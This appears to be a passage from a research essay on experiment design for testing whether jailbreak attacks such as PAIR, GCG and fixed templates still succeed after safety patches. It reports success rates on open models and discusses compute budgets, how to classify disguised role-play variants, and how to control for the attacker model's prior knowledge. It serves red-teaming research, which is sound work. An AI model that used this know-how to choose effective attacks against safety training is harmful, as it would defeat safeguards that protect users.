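The query limit can decide which attack or target looks better, so a success rate at a single limit can be misleading. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared PAIR, GCG and a set of fixed templates on ten open models. They counted the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) each attack required, including those used by the attacker and the judge. Within ten queries, PAIR broke one version of the Tulu 3 model on 75% of requests and the templates broke it on 67%. But the templates reached a 50% success rate with about half as much computation as PAIR. An attacker limited by queries would therefore choose PAIR against this model, but might prefer the templates if computing power were the main limit.

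The study also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, which is the closest it came to testing a patch.

| Attack, ten queries | Original Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

The extra training helped against PAIR, made little difference against the templates, and left the model more vulnerable to GCG. The researchers suggest that this is because the training used attacks in natural language, whereas GCG produces strings unlike anything the model had seen. The PAIR result depended on how much computation the attack used. With very little, PAIR did better against the specially trained model than against the original, and it did worse only as the search went on, so a tester with a small budget would have concluded that the training had made the model more vulnerable to PAIR.

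The experimenter should plot success against the number of queries in all eight conditions. If the bare prompt starts slowly but catches up with the standard prompt by the ninetieth query, the supplied strategies mainly save time. The experimenter should set the maximum number of queries before seeing any results, based on what a real attacker could afford. Wang and colleagues, for example, limited the attacks in their formal definition to $2,000 worth of queries.

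### When is a disguised variant a new strategy?

Suppose the patched model refuses plain role-play but complies when the attacker puts the role-play in code. Labellers might disagree about whether this is a known strategy in disguise or encoding, which was held out. Their choice can change the conclusion. If 7 of the 10 unlisted successes in the invented example combined fiction with some form of disguise, a strict labeller would count only 3 new successes in 200 requests. Plain repetition broke one request, so the experimenter could no longer rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

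Strategies have no natural boundaries, so the experimenter should write down a rule for telling them apart before the attack begins, have at least two people apply it independently, and report both a strict and a generous count. Measures of variety, such as Jailbreak-Zero's topic counts, don't replace this rule.

A more objective approach is to take a successful prompt apart. The experimenter removes the disguise and resends the prompt, then restores the disguise and removes the fiction. If the prompt works without the fiction, the disguise was enough and the success belongs to the held-out family. If it needs both parts, the attacker has found a combination the patch doesn't cover. Each version needs several trials. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) argues that one response is too unreliable for judging a prompt, and scores several. Removing a part can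 also make the prompt awkward or incoherent, so a failure doesn't always mean the missing part was the active one.

The distinction matters mainly for claims about discovery, because a developer has to repair any variant that gets past the patch, however the labellers classify it.

### What the attacker knew before it started

The attacker's prior knowledge is harder to control than its prompt. Even with the bare prompt, an attacker that uses a held-out strategy may be remembering it from training. If the attack succeeds, that still counts against the claim that the attack fails after a patch, but it isn't good evidence that the attacker discovered the strategy.

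The most practical remedy is to hold out strategies that researchers first described after the attacker's training data ended. A collection that keeps up with new attacks, as *Jailbreak Foundry* aims to do, could supply candidates. But Dabas and colleagues argue that most newly published strategies combine techniques that were public for years, and people may have discussed a strategy on a forum long before the paper appeared. The rule also encourages the use of older attacker models, which tend to be weaker, so a failure to find the strategy might only reflect the attacker's limited ability.

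Using strategies that a company's own testers found and never published avoids the problem of publication dates. But outsiders can't check such a test until the company reveals the strategies, and after that, nobody can use them with models trained on later text. The tester could deposit a sealed list of the strategies with a third party before the test, so that others can at least confirm which ones it included.

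A cheaper check is to ask the attacker model to list every jailbreak strategy it knows before it has any contact with the target. If it lists a held-out strategy, it didn't discover that strategy by probing the target. If it doesn't list the strategy, that is weaker evidence that a later use is a discovery, because models can often use things they don't mention when asked. Training an attacker on text with all the jailbreaks removed would be a much better control, but it would be expensive, and it would be hard to confirm that the filtering had caught everything.

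### Has anyone done this?

No published study appears to have run the full design, although one could have gone unnoticed in such a large literature. Wang and colleagues probably came closest, but they didn't hold out any of PAIR's strategies from the patch or vary the hints in PAIR's instructions. They also never gave the attacker the framing that still worked. Hu and colleagues varied the instructions in the Jailbreak-Zero experiments but had no patched target. Dabas and colleagues separated old attacks from new ones by date, but they were testing a defence and didn't compare attackers with different hints.

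Access to suitable models is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. The eight conditions in the invented example would take at most 144,000 queries to the two targets, and people would have to label 652 successes. Outside researchers could run the experiment on open models, or on any commercial model that its developer lets customers fine-tune, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. For most current commercial models, only the developer can make both the patched and the unpatched copy.
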